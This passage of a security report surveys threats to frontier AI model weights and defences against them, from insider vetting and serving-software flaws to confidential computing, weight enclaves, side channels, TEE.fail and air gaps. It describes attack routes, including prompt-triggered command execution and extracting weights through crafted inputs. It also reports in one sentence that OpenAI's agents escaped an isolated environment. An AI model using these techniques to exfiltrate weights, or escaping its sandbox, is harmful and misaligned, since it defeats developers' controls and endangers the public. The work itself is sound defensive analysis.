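People in the most sensitive roles are not rescreened much more often than people in the least sensitive ones. If a state recruits someone a month after a check, that person could work for it for a year before the next one. The SL5 Task Force therefore also requires new screening when a person moves to a more sensitive role or when monitoring turns up a warning sign.

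Because spies are rare, monitoring can flag far more honest staff than spies. Suppose one of a company's 1,000 employees is a spy, and a monitoring system flags 90% of spies and 1% of honest staff. It would flag about ten honest people, so a flagged person would have only about an 8% chance of being the spy. The company would have to investigate many innocent people, and staff who regularly phone or visit family abroad could easily come under suspicion more often than others.

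RAND also suggests that a company at SL3 place honeypots, which are decoys that no honest employee has a reason to open, and have outside experts test its defences against insiders. At SL4 the company would sometimes test its employees' integrity. Honeypots should produce fewer false alarms than general monitoring, but an insider who knows the real systems well may avoid them.

### What a private company may ask

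*Open Questions*, another part of the draft SL5 standard, lists monitoring in California and Illinois as an unsolved problem. Many leading AI companies are based in California, where state law gives employees rights over the personal data that employers collect and regulates background investigations. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects biometric data such as fingerprints. California also voids most noncompete agreements, so a developer there would struggle to stop someone in the top tier from moving to a rival, although it could still forbid them to disclose secrets. Federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors, which US intelligence agencies use routinely.

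Serious vetting is still possible, because a company can ask for consent and reserve its most sensitive jobs for people who give it. But stricter conditions make good engineers more likely to work elsewhere, and a developer competing for a few hundred specialists may relax those conditions. Nevo's proposal to seek exemptions from employment law would remove some legal obstacles but would not make intrusive checks more attractive to applicants.

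The draft standard also leaves open how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices with equivalent rigor. Records from another country may be incomplete or held by the government the company is worried about. Asking that government for them could reveal who is about to gain access to the weights. The company could interview references abroad, but they might be under the same pressure as the applicant's family.

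Developers that excluded foreign nationals would lose many of their best engineers, and US law generally forbids discrimination by national origin. Such a ban would also miss many spies. Hanssen and Montes, who each spied for many years, were US citizens with security clearances.

Their cases also show the limits of government vetting. But unlike a company, a government can compare an applicant's contacts with its files on foreign intelligence officers, search police and tax records, and prosecute people who lie on their forms. An employer that learned of an engineer's foreign business contact would usually have no way to tell whether that contact worked for an intelligence service.

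Thiergart and colleagues describe their five tiers as the closest a private company could feasibly come to government clearance. The Task Force is also working on a formal partnership in which government investigators would carry out the checks for the highest tiers. This would give developers some of the information they lack, although Thiergart thinks clearances take too long for the industry. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise expect that protecting know-how from the most capable states could require intensive vetting and limits on travel, remote work and communication, and that some of these measures might need government support.

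A state needs only one recruit if that person can copy the weights without help. A developer can prevent most of its staff from doing this with restricted software and joint approval, neither of which depends on knowing who is loyal. The state would then also need a second recruit, a careless approver or a software flaw.

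## Can weights be hidden from the servers that use them?

Restricted software and joint approval can stop most employees from copying the weights, but the servers that run the model still have to read them. Encryption can protect weights in storage and in transit between machines, but conventional chips must decrypt them to compute with them. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the frontier developer Anthropic, judges them not yet mature enough for models of this size.

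Someone who controls a server while it is running may be able to read the weights. Developers cannot remove this exposure, but they can try to confine it to the inside of a chip rather than the whole server.

### Training clusters and inference servers

In a training cluster, the weights change constantly, and engineers investigate failures and try out new code every day. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a paper on protecting models in accelerator memory, argues that developers can control training closely because the weights are short-lived and stay in a few tightly managed clusters. But their short life gives limited protection, because a thief who copies the weights near the end of training gets a model almost as good as the finished one. The frequent code changes also make it harder to use any defence that relies on approving every program in advance.

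The weights on an inference server no longer change, and its software can stay much the same too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that one well-designed program could load and run many models with few updates. But a popular product needs many such servers, often in a cloud company's data centres, and they must accept requests from anyone with an account. The same weights also stay in memory for as long as the service runs, so a thief who gets part of them one day can come back for the rest.

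### Flaws in the software that runs models

RAND's 2024 scores cover two ways of attacking the machines that train or run a model, and one way of avoiding them:

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Code execution triggered by a prompt | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Less secure extra copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

A crime syndicate would have a 60–80% chance of getting closer to the weights, whether it attacked the software or sent a prompt. An amateur would have a better chance with a prompt than with the software, probably because sending one requires only a customer's account. These estimates are rough because RAND's experts were very unsure about attacks specific to AI.

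A program called an inference server, or serving engine, receives each request, prepares it for the model and returns the answer. This program already has permission to use the weights, so an intruder who takes it over has often completed the first three steps of a theft at once.

In August 2025, Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* described three flaws in Triton, a popular open-source serving program from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Together, they could let someone with no login take control of the server. An error message first disclosed an internal detail, which the attacker could use to exploit one of the program's ordinary features. Wiz lists model theft first among the possible consequences but does not report an actual theft. NVIDIA acknowledged the report within a day and published a fix 81 days after receiving it.

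A similar flaw in vLLM, another open-source serving program, became public in February 2026. People download vLLM more than three million times a month, and an attacker could run commands on a vulnerable server by sending it a link to a malicious video, according to OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk*. This attack also used an error message. Operating systems place a program's data at random positions in memory so that attackers can't predict where it is. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, explains that the message reduced the number of guesses an attacker needed from four billion to about eight.

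The attacker also needed a second flaw, in the code that decodes certain images. That code came with FFmpeg, the video program in which Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the combination critical for several of the company's AI products, which contain vLLM. The maintainers fixed the problem, but NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) records another serious vLLM flaw in June. An attacker could exploit that one by publishing a malicious model for others to load, but only if vLLM was running in a particular mode.

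Frontier developers may use their own serving programs, which outsiders have less chance to study. But any product that accepts images, video and documents needs code to decode them, and few companies write all of that code themselves. The scores also date from before AI models made it easy to search such code for flaws.

Many products also let the model run programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. An attacker's text could then cause the model to run harmful commands, even if the serving program has no flaw. What those commands can reach depends on how well the company isolates the programs. OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment in July through flaws in a single service.

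### Copies outside the guarded servers

Encrypting the weights on the servers that run a model for the public does not protect unencrypted copies elsewhere, and a thief may be able to steal one of those instead. A developer rarely has only one copy of its weights. If a company saved the model every day during a three-month training run, it would have about 90 copies by the end, and the last few would be nearly as capable as the finished model. Researchers make more copies for experiments, and engineers keep backups.

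RAND estimated that a crime syndicate would have a 40–60% chance of getting closer to the weights through a less secure copy, and a state agency a better than 80% chance. The gap is plausible, since an agency can spend a year finding out what is on a company's network. From SL2 upwards, RAND recommends that companies keep weights only on servers, not on employees' own devices, and monitor copies across the network.

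Deleting an unneeded copy of the weights is much easier than redesigning a chip, but the company first has to find the copy, and somebody may have renamed it or converted it to a smaller number format. Allowing only a few systems to write weights to storage is easier than searching for copies that already exist.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest encrypting the weights as soon as training ends and destroying the unencrypted originals. For the most dangerous models, they also raise the possibility of training inside protected hardware, so that the weights never exist in readable form outside it. Even the developer could not read them directly. This would prevent nearly every insider from accessing the weights, but it would also make it much harder for engineers to find out why a training run had failed.

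A thief can also steal an encrypted copy and keep it, hoping that the key will leak or somebody will break the encryption. This threat matters most for models that will still be dangerous years later.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware, often called an enclave. Even the machine's own operating system cannot read what is in the enclave's memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a developer could use one to run a model:

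1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key management system, a separate service that controls who can decrypt them.
2. A server starts the enclave. The hardware calculates fingerprints of the software in it and signs them with a secret key of its own. The signed document is called an attestation. It also contains a new public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message that only this enclave can open.
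3. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the approved software. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it over.
4. The enclave decrypts the weights in its protected memory and runs the model. The hardware turns off the debugging tools that could otherwise show what the enclave is doing.
5. The enclave encrypts the answer before sending it out.

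An intruder who controls the rest of the server should see only encrypted data going in and out, and so should the cloud company's administrators, whom the developer would otherwise have to trust. NVIDIA proposes using this method to install proprietary models in customers' own buildings while the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights.

The accelerator complicates this process because it is separate from the server's main processor. In the safer arrangement, the accelerator has its own enclave and obtains the key itself, so the main processor only passes along encrypted data that it cannot read. In the other arrangement, an enclave on the main processor decrypts the weights, encrypts them again and sends them to a second enclave on the accelerator. Both enclaves then hold readable weights, so a flaw in either can expose them.

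RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for SL4 and SL5 once the technology is available, under three conditions. The hardware must resist physical attack, the encryption key must be created inside the enclave and stay there, and the code inside must be audited and signed in advance.

### What confidential computing leaves exposed

An attestation proves which program is running but not that it is safe. If a developer put a flawed version of vLLM in an enclave, the enclave would prove that it was running the approved version, receive the key and decrypt the weights. An attacker could then send the malicious video as an ordinary request and run commands in the one place where the weights are readable. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore advise keeping outside code in the enclave to a minimum. They also call the system that builds the enclave's software an extremely fruitful target,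 because malicious code added there would end up in the approved program.

When the developer fixes a flaw in the program, it has to withdraw approval from each old version as well as install the new one. If the key service still accepts an old version, a thief can start a copy of it, obtain the key and exploit the known flaw.

The key service is another weak point. Developers often find it easiest to use their cloud company's, but an intruder who takes over an administrator's account there may be able to change who is allowed to decrypt the weights. RAND's condition that the key never leave the enclave would prevent this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that it is hard to engineer, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage for a key.

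The draft SL5 standard identifies three further gaps in commercial accelerators. One is that they depend on the server's main processor. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, an enclave on that processor keeps other software out of the accelerator's memory and checks the code the accelerator runs. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to do both itself, so that it stays secure even if an intruder takes over the rest of the server.

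Vendors also exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. This is a serious limitation for a model in a customer's building, where the customer has unsupervised access to the machine. Jain and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's confidential computing restricts access to the accelerator's main memory but does not encrypt it. Encryption would slow the chip down too much, because the chip reads the model's weights from that memory again for every token.

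The third gap comes from combining operations that are harmless separately. A layer of a model multiplies its input by a table of weights. If the input is all zeros except for a single 1, the result is an exact copy of one column of the table. If an accelerator lets the server choose both the operations and their inputs, the server could therefore extract the weights one column at a time without running unapproved code.

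Thiergart and colleagues see two promising ways to prevent this. In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the accelerator's firmware checks that operations arrive in an approved order. The design also removes the need to trust the main processor. Alternatively, a developer could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that none of them leaks weights, alone or in combination. This does not require the chipmaker's help, but it complicates the developer's software. In their draft, they leave open whether either method would work for training, fine-tuning and research on a model's internals, where the sequence of operations changes far more often than in inference.

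According to Jain and colleagues, the technology can also protect at most 72 accelerators as a group, the number in a single rack of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system, and it does not encrypt traffic between racks. One rack is enough for an inference copy of a model that needs 13 accelerators, but a training run that spreads the weights over thousands would need some other protection for the connections between racks.

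Slower inference has also held back adoption. Jain and colleagues put the added delay at about 10–20% and conclude that most inference runs without confidential computing. An industry survey cited by VentureBeat found that 18% of organisations already used it in production and another 57% were piloting it. The survey covered all kinds of data, so it is weak evidence of how many developers protect their weights this way.

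### Scrambling the weights in memory

Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM to make the contents of an accelerator's memory useless to an attacker who reads them. Serving programs normally store a model's layers in order and in long, unbroken blocks because this is efficient, so someone who copies the raw memory can work out where each layer begins and put the model back together.

CloakLM loads a model's layers in random order and scatters each layer's weights over random two-megabyte pages of memory. It can shuffle the weights again while the model is running. It also fills the connection between the main processor and the accelerator with meaningless traffic, which leaves less capacity for an attacker to copy data unnoticed. The serving program keeps a map of where the weights are, so the model works as before.

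Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. In one experiment, they copied the accelerator's memory from outside the serving program and tried different arrangements of the pieces, looking for one that made the model give a known correct answer. To make the test harder for CloakLM, they gave the attacker the model's architecture. They reconstructed up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not reconstruct even 64 megabytes in the same time with it.

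The second experiment was less realistic. Jain and colleagues lacked the hardware to tap the connection, so they simulated the traffic a tap would record. Their target was a small image classifier, not a language model. They recovered the unprotected model perfectly, but when CloakLM shuffled the layers, the recovered copy's accuracy fell from about 90% to 50%, no better than chance.

Customers would hardly notice a slowdown, since Jain and colleagues measured no added delay in normal use. Loading took about 9 seconds longer for the smallest model and 36 seconds longer for the largest. At the same rate per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would take about 20 minutes longer, which is tolerable for a server that then runs for weeks. Each shuffle took roughly 1.5 seconds per accelerator, and shuffling once every 1,500 steps made no noticeable difference.

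The results depend heavily on the attacker's method. A 64-megabyte model fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways, far too many to try. But the pages still contain the real weights. An attacker who could tell from the numbers which pages belong together would have far fewer arrangements to try, and Jain and colleagues did not test such an attack. They say they aim to make theft harder, and they expect that determined attackers may eventually find a way around the defence. The extra traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to just over eight minutes, which would hardly hinder a state.

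CloakLM also assumes that the serving program and the operating system are secure. An intruder who had used the vLLM flaw could read the map. CloakLM is therefore a low-overhead addition for developers who rent machines and worry about other tenants or the machines' owner, but it does not protect against the software flaws described earlier.

### Weight enclaves

The draft SL5 standard protects a whole zone of machines as well as individual chips. Its weight enclaves are groups of systems that need direct access to the protected weights, and they are larger than the chip enclaves described above. They sit inside a wider company network that is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the outside world. Training, inference, fine-tuning and research on a model's internals take place in a weight enclave. Other research, including experiments that AI models run themselves, happens in the wider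 network.

A weight enclave runs only code that the company has tested and signed. The accelerators check each program's signature before running it and accept firmware only from the manufacturer. They also encrypt the data they send one another. When encrypted data arrives, the accelerator blocks the main processor's access to the relevant memory before decrypting the data, and it encrypts the results before restoring access. An intruder who reached a server in the enclave would still have to defeat the accelerator's protections and then get the weights out despite a physical cap on outgoing data.

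These rules would change how a company trains its models. Each weight enclave must be in a single building, and the company may not connect two enclaves directly by network. Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. Developers who spread one training run over several sites would need a different method, because those sites exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites could instead exchange updates once a day on hand-carried drives, but they admit that distributed training may be infeasible under these rules.

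The signing rule may be the harder one to follow. If engineers change the training code several times a day, the company must either test and sign each change quickly or make the engineers wait. Quick approval brings back the risk that a busy colleague will sign without looking. Developers could try out most changes on less dangerous models outside the enclave, as the draft allows, but some faults appear only at full scale.

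The design also depends on a set of chip security features that nobody yet sells together. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will exist in time.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed a facility that would avoid the difficulties of training by only running finished models. RAND describes it as an SL5 facility that developers can build today with proven technologies, whereas in 2024 it had said that SL5 was not yet possible.

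The design divides the facility into isolated partitions connected by data diodes, devices that physically allow data to travel in only one direction. A common type has a light source at one end of a fibre and a sensor at the other, so no software fault can make it send data backwards. An ordinary network connection carries some traffic both ways, so an intruder can use it both to send commands in and to get data out.

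A one-way link out of the facility could still carry weights disguised as answers, so security depends heavily on the systems that decide what may cross. RAND wants these to be formally verified, with a mathematical proof that each component does exactly what its specification requires. Ordinary testing can only show that a component behaved correctly in the cases tried. However, a proof does not rule out mistakes in the specification or a chip altered at the factory. Proofs are much easier for small components, which is one reason the design includes only the minimum of purpose-built features.

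This security would come with limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on physical access. RAND recommends the facility for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but says these constraints make it unsuitable for many other uses. RAND also calls for detailed design and prototyping to begin, so the claim that such a facility is possible now rests on the track record of its components rather than on a working example.

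### Could either design serve the public?

A weight enclave is air-gapped, so it could not serve the public. It is meant for models that a company uses only internally.

A model housed in RAND's design might be able to answer questions from outside, but the design would not suit a product like ChatGPT. Such a product searches the web, opens customers' files and runs programs, and its developer keeps changing how it does these things. A facility with fixed software could offer only a version that takes in text and returns text. A ministry or an emergency service might accept that, but most paying customers would probably prefer a rival's product that did more.

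A developer could separate the model from the rest of the product. Machines that hold no weights would decode images, search the web and run programs, and would send the model only simple, checked data. An attacker who used a flaw like the one in vLLM's image decoder would then take over a machine with customers' data on it but no weights. The servers that hold weights would need few programs, and those programs could stay the same for long periods because a finished model does not change. Confidential computing would be easier to use on these servers than in training.

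This would fall short of SL5, because the model would still take requests from strangers and send answers back, and the developer would have to protect many copies in many buildings. The developer would also have to accept slower answers and do a lot of engineering that customers never see, which is hard to justify while its rivals do neither. The case for doing it anyway is strong for a model that could help someone cause mass casualties, because most of the copies are on public servers.

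The sceptic jbash's objection to protecting "a file that's in use" still holds for current chips, because the weights sit unencrypted in the accelerator's memory even when confidential computing is on. But if the protections around that memory work, a thief can no longer read it remotely and needs physical access to the machine.

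## Can machines be protected from people who can touch or listen to them?

A person with physical access to a server can attack parts of it that software does not protect. Encryption provides only limited protection because, as RAND points out, an intruder can install a device that records the next legitimate user's password, or a program that copies the data once that user unlocks it. Someone who can't get into the room may still learn secrets from the power a chip uses or the radio waves it gives off.

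### Getting to the hardware

Nevo and colleagues scored seven physical routes in 2024:

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planting portable devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reaching sensitive machines directly | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Reaching devices in other places | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Evading locks, cameras and alarms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Defeating a device's hardware protection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
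| Breaking in with weapons | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Seizing the site with troops | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Planting a device is the easiest route because the attacker does not have to get past a guard. An attacker can leave a USB stick in the car park, perhaps with the company's logo on it, and an employee may plug it in to find out whose it is. In 2008, malware from a stick found in a car park on a Middle Eastern base infected US Department of Defense computers. An attacker can also buy a $180 charging cable with a hidden chip that gives remote control of a computer. A company can configure its machines to reject unapproved devices, which is easier on servers than on laptops because staff rarely need to plug anything into a server.

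Other intruders walk in under a pretext. RAND describes attackers who posed as night janitors at the London office of a Japanese bank and installed devices that recorded keystrokes, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. A foreign agency can also hire local criminals anonymously, at almost no risk to itself. Electronic locks and security cameras are computers, and they have flaws that intruders can exploit. One group of activists hacked into about 150,000 security cameras made by one company, and in some cases reached the customers' internal networks. The score of 1 for criminals who try to evade such systems therefore looks low, especially now that AI models can find software flaws cheaply.

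Employees also take devices to places with fewer guards. A state can inspect a laptop at an airport or enter a hotel room while the guest is out. Press reports said Chinese officials may have copied the contents of a US commerce secretary's laptop during a visit in 2007. A company at SL2 keeps no weights on laptops, so a thief would be looking for logins. Discarded storage drives are more dangerous because they may have held the weights.

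### Force, and states on their own soil

In 2007, masked robbers broke into a Chicago data centre, overpowered the guard and took server equipment. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. RAND cites this case but gives criminals at most a 20% chance of getting closer to the weights by armed break-in. Robbers can resell stolen servers even if the data on them is encrypted, but to get the weights they also need the key or access to a machine that is still running.

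Soldiers could overcome almost any private guard force. On the day of Myanmar's 2021 coup, troops broke into data centres across the country and held at gunpoint employees who resisted. A foreign army that did this would risk severe retaliation, which helps explain why seizing a site scores only 2 even for the most capable states.

These scores are mostly based on the assumption that the attacker is a foreign state that wants to stay hidden. A government acting in its own country can arrest the staff, keep the police away and order the building's owner to open the door. Storing decryption keys abroad would protect the encrypted copies in a seized building, but it would do less to protect the weights on running servers, which hold them in readable form.

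More developers may soon face this problem. Energy shortages and permit delays will push many new AI data centres outside the West, where they will be especially vulnerable, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank. A developer could use such sites only for less dangerous models, but it would then have less computing power for its best model.

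### What a running machine gives away

A side channel is information that a machine leaks through its physical behaviour. The power a chip uses to change a number depends slightly on how many of its digits change, and the changing currents also produce radio waves. Some calculations take longer with certain values. Traffic between a processor and its memory can show what kind of work the processor is doing, even if the data is encrypted.

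One recording is usually too noisy to reveal much, so researchers make thousands or millions. They guess a secret value, calculate the signal it should produce, and check how well that matches the recordings. The correct guess should match best.

Spies used such leaks long before academics wrote about them. The CIA studied the emissions of an Egyptian cipher machine and then listened to it with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy. More recently, researchers used $3,000 of equipment to extract decryption keys from a computer in another room.

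Many of RAND's experts thought it infeasible to extract a full set of weights through side channels, because they carry so little information. But a thief who has an encrypted copy of the weights may need only the key. A typical 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, and a one-terabyte model is about 30 billion times larger.

A model's architecture also contains little information to steal, since a short list of numbers can describe its layers and their sizes. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, whose own experiments are described below, cite earlier work that remotely exploited leaks about the architecture of image-recognition networks.

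An attacker who can watch the data itself as it moves is not limited by the small capacity of side channels. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) cites studies that reconstructed models by monitoring traffic to memory and between the main processor and the accelerator. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's confidential computing mode now encrypts the connection between the processor and the accelerator, and the links between accelerators. This should block the simplest version of the attack, but it does not protect links between racks.

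Nevo and colleagues scored side-channel attacks 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 for the five levels of attacker, from least to most capable. The 3 means they gave even a state's top-priority operation only a 40–60% chance of getting closer to the weights this way. The experts disagreed sharply about side channels, as they did about zero-days at scale. They may have disagreed partly because they had different targets in mind, since stealing a key is far more plausible than stealing a whole model.

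### Experiments on accelerators

Researchers have recovered weights through side channels, but only from small models or in small numbers. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an attack called BarraCUDA on the Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for devices such as robots. The researchers behind the attack knew the network's architecture, could choose its inputs, and placed a probe close to the chip. They recovered weights from about 15 million recordings made over ten days.

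*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) improved on this method. It targeted the parts of a chip that specialise in multiplying tables of numbers, which large models rely on heavily. The attack recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network running on a newer Jetson computer. It typically needed 100,000 to 300,000 recordings, whereas BarraCUDA had needed millions. It recovered one weight with about 10,000 recordings by combining several signals that depended on that weight.

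A trillion-parameter model has about 3.5 billion times as many weights as that layer. The work would grow somewhat less than that, because one recording can contain information about many weights, but the attacker would still have to calculate each of them. The attack also relied on setting most of the network's inputs to zero. A language model first converts each piece of text into a fixed list of numbers, so an attacker who can only send text cannot set most of those numbers to zero.

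The same researchers also tried listening from a distance. They ran a language model with about one billion parameters on an RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, and put an antenna a metre away behind glass. They could tell how many tokens the model produced, but recovering weights was much harder. They assumed they already knew seven neighbouring weights and tried to identify the eighth from 5,106 possible values. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one part of the model, but fifth and twelfth in two others.

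Horvath and colleagues call this a proof of concept that is not yet practical to exploit. They see more danger for companies that adapt a freely available model by training a small set of additional weights, because a thief would need to steal only those. Side channels can also expose a model's users. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes extracting prompts and answers from models on small devices.

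None of these experiments involved a data centre accelerator. In a data centre, thousands of machines running close together would add interference, and metal racks would block some of the signal. But IAPS warns that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side channels, and that outside researchers struggle to study it because the designs are secret. A state that obtained the designs could study them for years without publishing anything.

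### Breaking into protected processors

Attacks on confidential computing are closer to being useful to a thief. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed *TEE.fail*, an attack on the latest Intel and AMD server processors. They placed a device called an interposer between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic.

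According to The Hacker News (2025), the equipment cost less than $1,000. Earlier estimates for such a setup were around $170,000. The researchers recovered secret keys, including some from fully updated machines. The recovered keys included attestation keys, which a machine uses to prove that its protections are on. The researchers used the attestation keys to make NVIDIA's system accept AI programs that were running without any protection.

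The attack works because the same data written to the same address always looks the same after the processor encrypts it, until the key changes. An observer can't read the data directly but can see when a value repeats and work out some secrets from the repetitions. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a fix would require new hardware in the processor. An earlier Intel design for consumer computers resisted this type of attack by varying the encryption with every write.

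Battering RAM, another attack disclosed in 2025, exploits the same weakness on an older generation of memory. Its interposer makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through the second. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes the device as low-cost and notes that it evades the machine's startup checks. WireTap, a third attack from the same period, also used an interposer to extract an attestation key from an Intel server.

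AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside what its product is meant to prevent, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel does not plan one either, according to SC Media. This is consistent with what the companies had promised, but RAND's first condition for using confidential computing at SL4 is that the hardware must resist physical attack.

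None of these attacks recovered a frontier model's weights, but a thief with a stolen attestation key could impersonate a protected server and ask the developer's key service for the key that decrypts the weights. If the service accepted any genuine processor of the right type, the thief could take the attestation key from a machine bought for the purpose. A developer can reduce this risk by accepting only machines it has registered. *TEE Anchor* proposes such a safeguard, in which an organisation endorses its own machines. The developer must still prevent anyone from tampering with the registered machines.

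The main memory of a data centre accelerator is harder to reach because it usually sits in the same package as the processor, with no slot where someone could insert a device. An attacker might have to open the package with laboratory techniques. RAND mentions drilling, acid and lasers, and thinks that probably only large organisations that carry out many physical attacks develop this expertise.

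An amateur could afford the TEE.fail equipment but would have great difficulty installing it in a guarded server, whereas a bribed technician who repairs servers every day would not. RAND's score of 1 for criminals who try to defeat hardware protection therefore looks too low if they can recruit an insider. Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes extracting a fundamental secret from an older AMD server processor using only software.

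### Guards, walls and noise

RAND's physical defences become much stricter from SL3 to SL5:

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | At least two locked doors or checkpoints on every path | Nobody can get in alone or in a pair without further approval | Armed guards, and nobody works alone |
| Searches | About hourly for intruders and monthly for hidden devices | Phones and other digital devices banned near the machines | About weekly inspections for drill holes and replaced cables |
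| Emissions | No special measures | A separate room, away from windows and thin shared walls | Added noise, random delays and protection equivalent to that for top secret information |

Searches limit how long a hidden device can work. BarraCUDA needed ten days of recording, so an attacker could finish between monthly searches but probably not between weekly ones. Later methods need fewer recordings, and an attacker who only wants a key may need very little time.

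Added noise makes an attacker collect more data. Averaging *n* recordings reduces random noise by a factor of √*n*, so ten times as much noise requires 100 times as many recordings. That would lengthen BarraCUDA's attack from ten days to nearly three years. This protection is weaker if the noise follows a pattern that the attacker can subtract.

Constant-time operation completely removes timing leaks. If a calculation always takes as long as its slowest case, an attacker can't learn anything about the values from its duration. But this slows the calculation, which matters a great deal to a company that pays for thousands of accelerators, and it doesn't prevent leaks through power use or radio emissions.

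Horvath and colleagues say metal shielding would stop the leak they measured from a distance, but not one that a probe beside the chip can pick up. The draft SL5 standard's *Security Architecture Overview* calls for rooms with shielding against radio leaks and systems that smooth the power supply, plus shielded racks for machines that process the most sensitive models. It also calls for a small chamber between two doors at each entrance, so that nobody can slip in behind an authorised person.

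Tamper protection guards against intruders who get past all this. A tamper-resistant enclosure is hard to open without damage, and some designs erase their secrets if someone tries. At SL5, RAND recommends such an enclosure around any device that holds weights outside a completely isolated network. It specifies "Security Level 6" of a US government standard that has only four levels, so the exact requirement is unclear. Companies already use sealed devices to protect small secrets such as cryptographic keys. Sealing accelerators would be harder, because they give off much more heat and technicians need to replace faulty parts.

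Cables need protection too, because a tap on a data cable could capture weights as they move between machines. RAND scored eavesdropping and wiretaps 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5, and its scores for states are much higher here than for side channels. The recorder found at OpenAI in September was a simple example of eavesdropping. To protect cables, the draft standard calls for protected conduits over short distances. Longer connections between buildings would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the data.

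### Crossing an air gap

An air gap removes the easiest way for a distant attacker to send commands and receive data, but some connection remains because staff still have to bring in software, data and replacement parts. Nevo and colleagues scored five classes of attacker, from least to most capable, at 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4 for crossing an air gap. Those scores give most state operations only a 20–40% chance of success, but the most determined ones 60–80%.

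The best-known malware to cross an air gap is Stuxnet, a sabotage program that reached the isolated control systems of Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz. A mechanic allegedly carried it in on a USB device, after the attackers had set up front companies and broken into five suppliers. RAND also cites a study by the security company ESET, which counted 17 families of malware over 15 years that were built to cross air gaps. All of them used USB devices, and ESET suspected that states were behind every one. Nearly half could start without anyone opening a file, and nearly half could carry commands in as well as data out.

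Air gaps also fail by accident. Many classified networks automatically check that they can't reach the internet, and one expert told RAND that unintended connections occurred about 300 times a year. An attacker with a program already inside the network could wait for one of these connections.

A more active attacker could disable an important service and hope that engineers connect outside equipment to repair it. At SL5, RAND would forbid such connections even if the whole system were down. Following that rule would be expensive for an AI developer, because a stopped training run leaves thousands of accelerators idle. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) similarly notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about how to contain attacks and recover from them.

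Researchers have also sent data out of isolated computers by playing sounds too high for people to hear through the speakers, and by using internal cables and memory as radio transmitters. These methods usually require malware on the machine and a receiver nearby. Removing speakers and wireless parts blocks some of them, and shielding and a ban on phones make the rest harder. The methods are also slow, so they are better suited to stealing a key than the weights.

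### What builders have to plan for

Ordinary data centres have guards, locked doors and visitor logs, but few are designed to contain radio emissions. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compared widely used security standards with the needs of sites that train frontier models. It found that data centre standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emissions except for classified work. It also found no agreed way to treat the copies of a model saved during training as critical data. A site can therefore pass a respected security audit with no protection against someone outside picking up its emissions.

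IAPS reports that no security standard exists specifically for AI data centres. It recommends starting with a baseline of current best practice and adding stricter levels later. The draft SL5 standard instead starts with the strictest level. It borrows from ICD 705, the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive classified information, but suggests that these rules may need updating for AI data centres. The rules that apply would depend on whether the developer wants only to protect weights and keys, or also to prevent sabotage and the theft of research methods.

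A company can hire guards, ban phones and begin weekly inspections within months. It could probably add shielded racks to an existing hall if the floor, power and cooling allowed. Shielding a whole room is much harder once it has been built, because every pipe, cable and air duct that passes through the wall can let signals out. Moving entrances or giving one customer a separate room may require rebuilding part of the site. The company cannot add stronger memory encryption to a processor that lacks the hardware for it.

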